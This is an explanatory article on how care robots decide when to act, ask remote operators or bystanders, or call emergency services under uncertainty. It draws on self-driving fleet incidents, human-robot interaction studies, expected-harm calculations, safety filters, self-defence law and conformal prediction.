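Suppose a robot is steadying an older person by the forearm when they cry out and their knees start to give way. The robot can hold them up for about 20 seconds, and lowering them into the chair behind them takes 5 seconds, so it can wait at most 15 seconds before it starts to lower them. A remote operator might need 5 seconds to connect, 15 to look at the pictures and 5 to reply. That is 25 seconds in total, so the person would fall about 5 seconds before the reply arrived.

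The table compares this case with two others, using the same operator. All the times are illustrative.

| Situation | Time until harm | Time the robot's action takes | Longest wait | Operator's answer after 25 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm pressing a hand against a table | 0.1 s | 0.05 s | 0.05 s | Far too late |
| Person sagging in the robot's grip | 20 s | 5 s | 15 s | 10 s too late |
| Robot frozen in a doorway someone needs | 180 s | 5 s | 175 s | In time |

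If the operator's answer will probably come too late, the robot should start lowering the person at once and place the call while it does so. Once the person is sitting down, any further harm may be minutes away, and the operator has time to work out what is wrong.

A robot that can't tell why someone cried out also won't know how soon harm could occur. It should assume the shortest time that any plausible explanation allows, which will often mean acting before anyone answers.

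### Remote operators

An operator joins without having seen what led to the call. The robot should send live video and sound, along with a recording of the seconds before the person cried out, because the cause may already be out of view. It should also send what a camera can't show, such as how hard it is gripping and how much weight it is carrying. An operator can probably answer a narrow question, such as "Is she trying to pull away?", faster than "What should I do?"

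Self-driving cars provide the best evidence on how such calls work. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that its remote agents answer specific requests rather than watching the cars continuously, and that the car's software can use or reject their advice. Signals take a median of 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an agent in the United States, and 250 milliseconds if the agent is abroad. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

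Other companies have similar delays. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares seven American companies that operate self-driving vehicles. Among those that gave figures, the average one-way delay ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. All seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help.

These delays hardly matter for advice, because a person takes much longer to understand a scene than the signal takes to arrive. They matter a lot for direct control. At 150 milliseconds each way, a robot arm moving at 0.25 metres per second would travel 7.5 centimetres between sending a picture and receiving a command based on it, even if the operator reacted instantly. An operator can therefore tell a robot to let go of someone, but the robot's own sensors have to control the force while its hand opens. Most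 of the car companies also limit their operators to advice, but Tesla's operators can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles (16 kilometres) per hour.

A robot's call for help can fail because of a bad connection. Several companies told Markey's office that their vehicles typically pull off the road if they can't reach an operator in time. The office objects that this assumes the vehicle can pull off the road without advice, which is a reasonable worry because the vehicle called when it was unsure what to do. A care robot halfway through lifting someone has the same problem, so it should work out how to put them down before it starts the lift.

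The operator can also be wrong. The companies assured Markey's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice. But the US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Software can reject bad advice only if it can independently recognise that the advice is bad, and a robot usually asks for help because it can't judge the situation itself. Force sensors can provide a partial check. If an operator sees a frightened face and tells the robot to let go, the robot should first use these sensors to check that it isn't carrying the person's weight.

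Even an operator who answers quickly may decline to act, as Waymo's remote support did during the attack in May 2026.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at junctions for an answer and added to the congestion.

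Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a more detailed account. Some traffic lights had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for help rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a car that can't proceed without outside help. Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car.

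San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, counts at least 63 retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. Its figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis is probably the number of stops rather than cars, since many cars must have stopped more than once.

According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. City staff also had trouble reaching the company. They called its hotline for emergency workers 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The Voice of San Francisco quotes the city's emergency director, Mary Ellen Carroll, as saying the mayor got through "pretty immediately" once he tried the company's executives.

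Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the software in Waymo's cars did not appear to have failed, and blamed an "operational management failure". Each car's request for help was sensible, but Waymo had too few people to answer them all at once. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he argues that regulators should demand proof that such fleets can cope with an earthquake.

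Waymo has since added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights spike. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, it apologised but would not disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars or how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic.

Since 1 July 2026, California law has required companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, according to the text on FindLaw. The requirement should prevent another 53-minute wait, but it doesn't limit how long a car can wait for its own operator.

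A fleet of care robots could overwhelm its operators if many robots called for help at once. Suppose a company has 20 operators and 1,000 robots in one city, and each robot makes two one-minute calls a day. On average, fewer than two operators would be busy at any moment. But if a thunderclap frightened people across the city and 400 robots called in the same minute, the last would wait about 20 minutes.

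If several robots call for help after hearing the same thunderclap, sorting the calls by how long each robot can wait would be safer than having one operator answer them all, because one of the robots may be beside someone who has really fallen. A robot holding someone up should be answered before one standing in an empty corridor.

### Asking a bystander

Someone in the same room can often help sooner than an operator, and can do things an operator can't, such as take a person's other arm. The robot has to tell them what is wrong and what to do, in a sentence or two they can follow without training.

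People are usually willing to help a robot that has got stuck. In *Help, Anyone?* (2016), Bajones, Weiss and Vincze had 19 pairs of people build Lego models with a wheeled robot that carried bricks between them. A hidden experimenter steered the robot and deliberately made it fail. The robot then asked for help in specific terms, such as "I'm stuck. Please push me away from the obstacle."

Participants helped in all 112 failures, although one pair did so only after an experimenter told them to follow the robot's instructions. The person who had last given the robot a command helped in 90% of cases, and the person closest to it in 79%. These figures overlap because the same person was often both. Bajones and colleagues therefore propose that a robot first ask whoever last gave it a command, then whoever is closest, and move on to someone else if it gets no reaction. Naming one person also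 makes it harder for people in a group to assume that somebody else will help.

Frequent requests for help soon annoyed the participants. They were calm and needed the robot to finish their task. Pushing a robot off an obstacle is also much easier than stepping into what may be a fight.

Experiments on robot abuse come a little closer to that situation. In *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms* (Tan, Vázquez and colleagues, 2018), 48 people did a memory task beside an actor who insulted a small toy robot, shook it and finally knocked it over. Thirty-eight set the robot upright in front of the actor, after 7 seconds on average, and seven more did so after he left the room. Twenty-seven discouraged the abuse in words, but nobody told him outright to stop. Some of those who said they hadn't intervened felt that it wasn't their place or that they didn't know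 him well enough.

In a study by Tan and colleagues, the robot either ignored abuse, acted sad and angry, or looked sad and shut down for 15 seconds. People rated the verbal abuse as worse when the robot shut down, at 6.6 out of 7 compared with about 5.1 for the other two responses. This suggests that shutting down may also signal to people nearby that something is wrong. But the study found no significant difference in how many people stepped in, and some participants found the angry robot's noises annoying.

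Other robots may be able to prompt people to intervene. IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?* describes an experiment in which Connolly and colleagues at Yale had an actor mistreat one of three toy robots. Participants were more likely to intervene when the other two turned towards the victim and looked sad than when they did nothing. But when the robots looked sad, the actor also remarked that they "looked sad for him", so his comment may explain part of the difference. Five people who did not intervene said they felt shy, scared or uncomfortable about confronting him.

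Some onlookers may join in mistreating a robot. In research led by Taeshik Gong, some people copied the mistreatment of a robot, while others felt empathy for it (Robotics & Automation News, 2025). In a pilot for the Yale experiment, a robot knocked down something the participant had helped build, and the participant then mildly mistreated a robot too.

In all these experiments the victim was a robot, and in the first two laboratories people ran little risk by helping it. They may be more willing to help a human, but also more afraid of the attacker. A robot should therefore make small, safe requests, such as "Can you see whether she is breathing?" It should not ask a stranger to pull people apart, because the stranger could get hurt. It should also avoid relying on a child or on the person it suspects of causing the harm.

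### Whether people believe the warning

A bystander may hear a robot's warning and ignore it. In *How a Robot's Social Credibility Affects Safety Performance*, Holthaus, Menon and Amirabdollahian tested whether this depends on the robot's manners. Thirty people solved Sudoku puzzles in a house at the University of Hertfordshire while a robot interrupted them with four warnings: the oven was on, some power sockets were on, some sockets were still on, and another robot was overheating.

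For one group, the robot kept a suitable distance, approached from the front with its head up and began with "Excuse me?" For the other group, it broke these social norms by passing too close, interrupting from behind with its head down and saying "Hey!" The warnings themselves used the same words in both groups.

In Menon's *Considering human/machine interactions*, the two groups differed most in their response to the second warning about the sockets, with 71% of the first group responding and 31% of the second. The rates were 79% and 50% for the oven warning, and 79% and 56% for the overheating robot. Some people in the second group got up to look but left the hazard as it was.

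Both accounts list 15 people per group, but the percentages don't fit groups of that size. They fit groups of 14 and 16, in which case the largest gap would be 10 of 14 people against 5 of 16. If manners had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time (Fisher's exact test). It was also the largest of four comparisons, which further weakens the evidence. Holthaus and colleagues call the study preliminary and report no statistically significant difference.

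The result is still plausible, and it is a problem for a robot that has misread a situation. The robot may need to warn people just after it has lurched, grabbed someone or come up behind them, when they have the least reason to trust it. It should stop, move into view if it can do so safely, and state what it has detected so that people can check for themselves. False alarms probably reduce trust further. In the experiment, fewer people responded to the second socket warning than to the first, although the second was true.

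### Calling an ambulance or the police

A robot that calls emergency services by itself should be able to answer the dispatcher's questions about where the person is, what has happened, whether they are awake and breathing, and how responders can get in. It should also say whether it is holding the person. An ambulance usually takes minutes to arrive, so the robot or a bystander has to keep the person safe until then.

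The main argument for automatic calls is that some people can't call for themselves. Someone who has had a stroke alone at home may lie on the floor until a visitor comes, and a robot that needs permission to call wouldn't call any sooner. Even a robot that makes automatic calls rather unreliably could save such a person's life.

False alarms are the obvious objection. With the detector from the earlier base-rate example, 1,000 robots would place about 2,000 false calls a day and only 19 correct ones. No emergency service could handle so many false calls, which would delay help for other people.

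For medical emergencies, a short check could prevent most false calls. The robot could ask loudly, "Are you hurt? I will call an ambulance in 20 seconds unless you tell me not to." This delay is small compared with the ambulance's journey. If 99% of unhurt people answered and everyone in real danger stayed silent, the 2,000 false calls would fall to 20, and about half of all calls would be right. In practice, someone who is deaf or asleep may not answer, and someone having a heart attack may insist that they are fine.

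The same check would fail for suspected violence, because an attacker can tell the robot not to call. Announcing the call could also provoke them. But if the robot silently calls the police, it may report an assault when a carer is restraining a confused patient who is about to run into the road, or when two brothers are wrestling. The officers may then arrive expecting a violent criminal and use force against someone who has done nothing wrong.

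A remote operator could check the pictures before the robot calls the police, which might add half a minute but would catch many misreadings. If no operator answers, the robot should tell the police what it has observed without interpreting it. "A man is holding a woman's arm and she is shouting" is more accurate than "A man is attacking a woman", and it lets officers consider an innocent explanation. When a person asks the robot to call the police, it should call without waiting for an operator's check.

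Privacy is harder to settle because the useful evidence may be video of someone undressed in a bathroom, and a police officer who sees it may notice things unrelated to the emergency. *Expect the Unexpected* (2021), a paper on robot failures from Ben-Gurion University, raises the question of who should decide what a robot may share and with whom, but doesn't answer it. An owner can agree in advance to automatic ambulance calls, or choose to have the robot send only a location and a short description. Visitors and care workers usually haven't agreed to anything, which is a reason to send only what the dispatcher needs.

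The paper also describes a robot that starts a fire in a shopping centre. Bystanders who would normally help it may refuse, worried customers may overwhelm the company's call centre, and a slow robot that tries to lead people out may block the exit. A robot that freezes in a hallway after calling an ambulance may also block the exit. While it waits for the ambulance, it should clear the way to the person if it can move safely.

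## Choosing an action when the robot is unsure

A robot that has called an ambulance still has to decide what to do with its arms and wheels until help arrives. It can compare its options with the rule of least expected harm. For each action, it multiplies the probability of every possible truth by the harm the action would do if that truth held, then adds up the results:

Expected harm of action a = Σ P(t) × H(a, t), summed over every possible truth t

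The robot then takes the action with the smallest total.

### The forearm case in numbers

Suppose a care robot is holding an older person's forearm when the person cries out. The robot considers three explanations: the grip hurts, the person is losing their balance, or they are upset about something else. It can freeze, open its hand, let go and step back, or loosen its grip while asking what is wrong.

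All the numbers in the table are invented. Harm runs from 0 (none) to 100 (a broken hip). The robot's first estimate is a 40% chance that the grip hurts, a 30% chance that the person is losing their balance and a 30% chance that something else has upset them. In the second estimate, these chances are 35%, 35% and 30%.

| Action | Harm if the grip hurts | Harm if they are losing balance | Harm if something else is wrong | Expected harm, first estimate | Expected harm, second estimate |
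|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 20 | 10 | 1 | 11.3 | **10.8** |
| Open the hand | 2 | 80 | 2 | 25.4 | 29.3 |
| Let go and step back | 4 | 90 | 5 | 30.1 | 34.4 |
| Loosen the grip and ask | 6 | 26 | 1 | **10.5** | 11.5 |

For example, the first total for loosening the grip is 0.4 × 6 + 0.3 × 26 + 0.3 × 1 = 10.5. Loosening the grip is the best action on the first estimate, but freezing is best on the second.

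The answer is still useful even though it changes so easily, because the two actions are almost equally harmful near the switching point, and choosing the wrong one adds less than a point of harm. Opening the hand would be a much bigger mistake. If the chance that something else is wrong stays at 30%, opening the hand becomes the best action only when the chance of a loss of balance is below about 4%.

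Stepping back is worse than opening the hand in every column, so a robot using this table would never choose it, whatever the probabilities. But the table leaves out the possibility that the person is afraid of the robot, in which case stepping back might do the least harm.

A quick check can help more than a more precise calculation. Suppose the load on the robot's hand rises 80% of the time when someone is losing their balance and 20% of the time otherwise. Starting from the first estimate, a rising load raises the chance of a loss of balance to 63%, and freezing is clearly best, with an expected harm of 10.7 against 17.8 for loosening. If the load isn't rising, the chance drops to 10% and loosening is clearly best, with an expected harm of 6.0 against 11.7 for freezing. On average, the check reduces the expected harm from 10.5 to 7.8, so it is worth making if the delay adds less than 2.7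 points of harm.

The harm scores are harder to check than the probabilities. If a designer scored a painful grip at 15 instead of 20, freezing would be the better choice under the first estimate too. The person being gripped might score it at 40. *RobotValues* (2026), a test of household robots, deliberately uses situations in which reasonable observers could disagree about what a careful robot should do. A care robot's owner could settle some of these disagreements in advance, for instance by telling it they would rather have a bruise than risk a fall.

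### Limits that the sum can't override

In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) use a similar sum to choose a robot's next movement. Their software proposes up to 16 short movements. For each one, a neural network predicts how far the movement would advance the task and how likely the robot is to collide, get stuck or fail. The software combines these predictions into a score, with penalties for jerky movement and for the network's uncertainty.

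A safety filter then rejects every movement that fails any of eight fixed checks, such as whether the robot would stay balanced. The robot carries out the first part of the best-scoring movement that passes, then repeats the process.

Zhong and colleagues argue that a very large penalty for collisions in the score can't reliably replace the filter, because a network can underestimate the chance of a collision by enough to cancel out any finite penalty. This rules out what would otherwise be a simpler design. The forearm table has the same weakness. If the harm of opening the hand during a loss of balance is raised from 80 to 800, the hand opens only when the estimated probability of a loss of balance is below about 0.3%, instead of 4%, but an overconfident model could still report 0.1%. Better training can make such estimates more accurate, but it is safer here to have a fixed rule that the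 hand must not open while it is carrying more than a set weight, whatever the model estimates.

Fixed rules are also faster. On the robot's own computer, the filter took 14 milliseconds and the whole decision typically took 590 milliseconds. The robot therefore doesn't wait for the network. If the latest scores are too old, it goes on without them but still applies the filter.

The filter protects only against dangers included in its model of the robot and its surroundings. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a person who moves into the robot's path after the check. Such a filter also has no information about whether a permitted movement will frighten someone.

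### Fallback ladders

Sometimes no proposed movement passes the filter. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, the researcher Robey explains that shutting down was often enough for older robots, when engineers could anticipate most risks, but that robots controlled by AI need several layers of protection.

Zhong and colleagues use a fallback ladder, an ordered list of default actions. The robot brakes, then reverses to the last state in which the filter allowed a movement. It then replans, using more proposals that each cover a shorter time. If that fails, it asks a person to take over by remote control.

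The robot is supposed to try these steps in order until one succeeds. But Zhong and colleagues also say that braking is always available as long as the robot's model is sound, in which case the robot would never go past the first step. Success presumably means the robot can continue its task.

They tested the system on ten long object-handling tasks in simulation, with 600 runs for each version.

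| Version | Completed the task | Collided | Got stuck | Used the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scores or filter | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Filter only | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Scores only | 59% | 9% | 10% | 0% |
| Random choice, with filter | 31% | 7% | 22% | 12% |
| Scores and filter | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |

The filter prevented most of the collisions but left the robot stuck more often, a problem that adding the scores corrected. The full system's task completion rate was three percentage points higher than that of the scores alone, which could easily be due to chance. Its collision rate was also lower, at 3% against 9%, and that difference is too large to attribute to chance.

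Zhong and colleagues count how often the robot uses the ladder because a robot that keeps stopping can have few collisions and still be useless. The version that chose at random collided less often than the one with scores alone but completed only about half as many tasks.

They also planned to count each step of the ladder separately, but they reported only a combined figure. The full system's 8% could therefore be mostly brief stops or mostly calls to an operator. The difference matters for a care robot, because braking 20 times a day and recovering within seconds is a minor nuisance, but needing an operator 20 times a day may make the robot too expensive to run.

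### Should the call come last?

A robot that has run out of permitted movements beside a shelf can reasonably leave asking a person until last, because trying again harms nobody and each success saves an operator's time. But Gao and colleagues note that while fewer human interventions may cut costs, withholding help that a robot needs can make it less safe.

If someone may already be hurt, a delay in calling an operator can decide whether help arrives in time. Suppose the robot spends 1 second braking, 5 reversing and 10 replanning before it calls, and the operator takes 25 seconds to answer. The answer would come after 41 seconds. If the robot could hold up a sagging person for 35 seconds and needed 5 of those to lower them, it could wait only 30. An operator called at the start would answer after 25 seconds, which is soon enough.

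Calling requires no movement, so the robot can call while it brakes. The drawback is more false alarms. However, the robot can cancel the call if the person says they are fine, and the earlier fleet example suggests operators could handle the routine ones.

Reversing is also a poor second step for a robot touching a person, because moving could drag them, as the Cruise taxi dragged the woman underneath it.

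Moving on when a step fails is one feature worth copying from Zhong and colleagues' ladder. In Cao and colleagues' battery simulation, an arm that held still completed far fewer tasks than one that retreated. A care robot steadying someone by the forearm could hold its arm steady while it calls, then loosen its grip and ask what is wrong. If the person's weight keeps dropping, it could lower them into a chair. It should let go and move away only once something else is supporting them.

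### Half-finished actions

A robot can't always take the next step on a ladder from its current position. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) explains in *Physical AI Safety*, an article for factory engineers, that physical actions are not atomic, meaning they can stop partway. A bank transfer either goes through or doesn't, but a robot lifting a person can stop halfway and leave them suspended in the air.

A robot moving a person from a chair to a bed can freeze or let go while the chair still carries their weight. Once they are in the air, letting go would drop them and freezing would leave them hanging, so the robot has to go on to the bed or back to the chair. If the person says "stop" when the bed is two seconds away and the chair is six, continuing to the bed is the quickest way to end the lift. The robot should tell them this, because otherwise it will seem to be ignoring them.

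One check in Zhong and colleagues' filter allows a movement only if the robot could still brake safely after carrying out the next portion of it. But a robot holding someone in mid-air can brake and still have no good option, so it needs a plan for setting the person down from every point in the lift.

Two recent benchmarks test whether AI systems respond properly to interruptions. *LUDIUS* (2026), for household robots, includes corrections that arrive after the robot has started acting. In one example, someone calls "Oh wait!" just after the robot has picked up a drink, a mistake that is easy to undo.

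*NAQD Env* (2026) tests software agents, but its rules suit robots well. Withdrawing an action stops the part the agent has not yet done but never undoes the rest. An agent can also "narrow" an action by carrying out only a safe part of it, just as a robot can loosen its grip without opening its hand. A stopped agent may resume only when every reason for stopping has gone. A care robot that stopped because someone cried out and a child was in its way should therefore not start again just because the child has left.

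Gill-Lakhowal proposes testing robots by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing what they do with an exit plan engineers approved beforehand. Engineers should also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors. Gill-Lakhowal separates withdrawn permission from faults and hazards, because a safe action can still be unauthorised. For example, a care home resident may refuse to be lifted even when lifting them would do no harm.

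Random tests need many repetitions to find brief weak points. If a ten-second lift has a half-second stretch with no safe exit, each random interruption has a 5% chance of landing in it. Testers would need 59 interruptions for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. They should use a weighted dummy and also deliberately interrupt the lift when the load shifts from the chair to the robot and from the robot to the bed.

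### When someone threatens the robot

A robot may also have to respond when someone kicks it or tries to push it over. Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023), in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, recommend that robot companies publicly state that a person's physical wellbeing always matters more than the robot's. They draw on US self-defence law, which generally requires that a person reasonably believe physical harm is imminent and respond proportionately. A belief can be reasonable even if it is wrong. Because a robot is property and has no right to preserve itself, a person who reasonably fears it may be justified in destroying it, even if the threat to them is less serious.

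For example, a delivery robot might follow someone home at night, quietly and at a constant safe distance, then speed up to pass. Each movement keeps the person physically safe, but they could reasonably think that something is stalking them.

The risk of misreading is another reason to rank the robot's safety below people's. Someone who hits a robot may be attacking it or trying to get out of its grip. A robot that treated the blows as an attack and pushed back would hurt a person it had already trapped.

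Even a small weight on the robot's own safety could cause harm. In the forearm table's first estimate, loosening the grip beats freezing by only 0.8 points. If the robot counted one point against loosening its grip because its hand might get damaged, it would freeze and keep squeezing. A designer can avoid this by counting damage to the robot only when two actions are equally safe for people.

There is still a good case for letting a robot protect itself by leaving or giving a warning. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), a study of how people respond to robot abuse, notes that people often abuse robots that have not threatened or provoked them, so behaving well is not enough to keep a robot safe. Other people may also depend on the robot. *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense* (Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues, 2023) suggests studying attacks on a nurse robot, where damage to the robot could lead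 to deaths. A broken robot can also drop whoever it is carrying.

Leaving may calm the situation because people see stepping back as withdrawal. Zhu and colleagues cite *Rowe v. United States*, in which Rowe kicked a man, stepped back, and was then attacked with a knife. The court held that stepping back had restored Rowe's right to self-defence.

People may not interpret a robot's movements the way they interpret a person's. In one experiment that Zhu and colleagues describe, people found robots more trustworthy when they approached quickly, but humans more trustworthy when they approached slowly. A robot that backs away should therefore also say that it is leaving. It shouldn't leave if it is physically supporting someone, or if an injured person has no other way to reach help.

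### When a robot witnesses violence

Cooney and colleagues argue that robots might one day defend people by force. An attack can be over before the police arrive, bystanders who step in risk injury, and people can repair or replace a damaged robot. They also point out that a robot that does nothing lets an attacker hurt an innocent person.

In a study of what the public would accept, 299 people in Japan and 249 in the United States watched eight short animations. In each one, an attacker went for a victim and a defender stepped in. Viewers used a seven-point scale to rate how acceptable they found the defender's actions.

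Viewers in Japan and the United States were most accepting of a humanoid robot that pushed or disarmed an attacker who was using lethal force. They were least accepting of a robot that used lethal force itself and of a self-driving car that acted as the defender. Japanese viewers' rating of the car was the only one below the midpoint of the scale. Japanese viewers preferred a human defender to a robot, while Americans showed no significant preference. Americans were more accepting than Japanese viewers of lethal force by a robot.

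The survey is weak evidence for letting robots step in physically, because the animations made it obvious who was attacking whom. None showed a robot pushing a father who was play-fighting with his son. Viewers also couldn't say whether they would prefer the robot to call for help. The American answers may be less reliable than the Japanese ones, because the researchers discarded 58 of 307 for missing data or identical ratings throughout, compared with 5 of 304 in Japan.

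The main finding of *Trust in Robot Self-Defense*, a follow-up by the same group (Duarte, Shiomi and colleagues, 2023), is that people would prefer a competent robot that tries to help and is remotely operated by a human. An operator could catch some misreadings, but one who needs 25 seconds to answer would miss much of a short attack.

The strongest evidence that a robot could reduce violence comes from *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025), in which participants played a school shooter. When a robot approached them aggressively with lights and smoke, they shot 46.6% fewer victims than when there was no robot. The researchers acknowledge that a real shooter might learn to ignore the robot or destroy it. If a robot mistook a school play for a shooting and responded the same way, it would cause panic, and the smoke could injure someone with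 asthma.

The case for force therefore depends mostly on how often the robot is right. A robot that used the detector from the earlier base-rate example and pulled people apart at every alarm would seize about 105 innocent pairs for each real attack, and some of those people would fall or fight back. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that a defending robot would have to tell real attacks from jokes, skits and play-fighting, and that criminals might trick it into seeing a threat.

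A robot that defends someone would also need some authority to use force, which a care robot does not have. Asaro (2016) points out in *Hands up, Don't Shoot!* that violent force is not usually acceptable for humans or robots, but that the state authorises police officers to use it in certain circumstances.

Cooney and colleagues also list responses that don't involve force. A robot can sound an alarm, call the police, record what happens, or try to calm or distract the attacker. Asking "Is everyone all right?" does almost no harm if two brothers are only wrestling, and it may make an attacker realise that someone is watching. Standing between two people is riskier, because the robot may block the victim's way out.

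Violence between partners at home is harder still. *Designing Robots to Help Women* (2024) discusses earlier work by Winkle and Mulvihill, who suggest that home sensors might help detect such violence but advise caution. They also explored how an abuser could use a robot against a partner. Cooney and colleagues add that a victim may not want help, for fear of what the abuser will do later. Unless someone's life is in danger, the robot could wait until the abuser has left and then ask the victim whether to call anyone.

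## Training robots to stop or ask when they are unsure

Calculating expected harm in the forearm example requires a probability for each explanation of the cry. A neural network will always supply one, but a network that assigns 90% probability to its answers may be right only 70% of the time. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses a model's past errors to set the confidence threshold it must reach before the robot acts without asking for help. Engineers have mostly tried it on robots that sort and move objects, so using it for robots that deal with frightened or injured people is an extrapolation.

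### From past errors to a threshold

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied conformal prediction to robots that plan with a language model. In one of their examples, someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. Their system, KnowNo, has the language model write four possible next steps and adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then chooses among the five in a multiple-choice question, where each option has a letter. KnowNo uses the probability the model gives each letter as its confidence in that option.

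Because these probabilities are unreliable, the designers calibrate them:

1. They collect cases like those the robot will meet, and a person labels the right option in each.
2. They give each case an error score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option. If that confidence was 0.7, the score is 0.3.
3. They sort the scores and choose one near the top as the threshold.
4. In a new case, the robot keeps every option whose confidence is at least 1 minus the threshold.
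5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who can choose an option or halt the robot.

The threshold's place in the sorted list, k, depends on the number of cases, N, and the error limit, ε:

k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

With 100 cases and a 10% error limit, k is 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, which rounds up to 91, so the threshold is the 91st smallest score. The formula uses 101 because the new case is added to the original 100. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to land in any of 101 positions. The chance that it is no higher than the 91st smallest is 91/101, or 90.1%. Using the 90th smallest would give 89.1%, just short of the 90% target.

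Suppose the 91st smallest score is 0.8, so a care robot keeps every explanation of a cry to which its model assigns a probability of at least 20%. The earlier estimates were 40% for a painful grip, 30% for a loss of balance and 30% for something else, so all three explanations remain and the robot asks. If the estimates were 85%, 10% and 5%, only the painful grip would remain, and the robot would loosen its hand without asking.

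In that second case, the robot ignores a 10% chance that the person is about to fall. The method accounts for how likely each explanation is, but not for how much harm overlooking it would do. A designer could correct this by keeping a possible fall on the list until its probability drops below, say, 1%.

### What the 90% means

The robot is guaranteed to keep the right option in at least 90% of new cases. This holds however bad the model is, because a worse model has higher error scores, which loosen the threshold and make the robot ask more often. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the system still met its 85% target but needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for their usual model.

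A robot that meets a 90% target may still be wrong more than 10% of the time when it acts alone. Suppose it acts alone in 40 of 100 cases and asks in the other 60. All ten permitted errors could fall among the 40, so it would be right in only 30 of those cases, or 75%.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the designers might have collected. With 100 cases, there is about a 45% chance that their set leaves the true rate below 90%, and a 1% chance that the rate is below about 82%. To be 99% sure of reaching 90%, they would have to use the 97th smallest score, which would make the robot ask more often. Ren and colleagues made this kind of adjustment with 400 cases, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks.

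The guarantee also does not apply to each person separately. If 5% of a robot's encounters are with one resident who has dementia, the robot could misread every one of them and still keep its overall error rate within a 10% limit.

Even when the robot chooses correctly, it may fail to carry out the action. In tests with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, the planner chose correctly in 87% of trials, but the robot completed the task in only 76%, compared with 51% without help. The guarantee also assumes that people answer honestly and that the language model receives an accurate description of the scene.

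Tasks with several steps need a further change, because each action affects what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues calibrated on whole tasks, scoring each by the step at which the model was least confident in the right option. They then tested a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences. With a 75% success target, the robot completed 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help, but it asked in 92% of the trials. Asking that often may be tolerable when the robot is sorting toy food, but would probably exhaust someone it is helping out of a bath.

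### Acting, asking or handing over

KnowNo assumes that the robot can do whatever the planner chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops that assumption. In this system, the robot's control network proposes ten sequences of movements, and a second network, called a world model, predicts what the cameras would see during each one. A Gemini model describes the predicted outcomes, and another chooses the description that best fits the instruction, or "none of the above".

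The group calibrated this choice on 80 cases with an 85% target, which sets the threshold at the 69th smallest score. If only one sequence of movements remains after the robot applies this threshold, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a question, such as which bin the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take control of the arm.

Yuan and colleagues' score differs from KnowNo's when a case has several right options. It uses the model's lowest confidence in any of them, so the robot tends to keep them all instead of just one. This matters when a person hasn't said which option they prefer, because the robot should ask instead of guessing.

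They also made the model less overconfident before calibration. Someone might tell the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand. If all ten proposed sequences use the right-hand hole, the model tends to accept one without accounting for the possibility that the person is left-handed. The group therefore has the model list what the person might mean, estimate how likely each meaning is, and then judge the proposals under each one. A care robot could likewise list possible reasons for a cry before judging what to do.

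In one experiment, a robot arm placed a cup in one of two bins. Half of the 40 instructions were ambiguous, such as "move the cup to a bin". On those 20, an uncalibrated version of the system took a wrong action eight times and succeeded ten times. The calibrated version took a wrong action twice, succeeded 13 times and correctly asked a person for help the other five times. Calibration therefore prevented most of the mistakes, although 20 trials are too few to estimate the effect precisely.

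The system depends on the world model predicting outcomes correctly. Predicting where a cup will land is much easier than predicting whether someone will panic when a robot steps back.

### Turning takeovers into training data

When a person takes control, the robot can record their actions and compare them with those its own network would have produced. Yuan and colleagues train a small additional network to predict the difference, and use another network to determine when to apply this correction. They add corrections to only half of the proposed movements so that the robot keeps its old skills. They then recalibrate the threshold because the robot now behaves differently.

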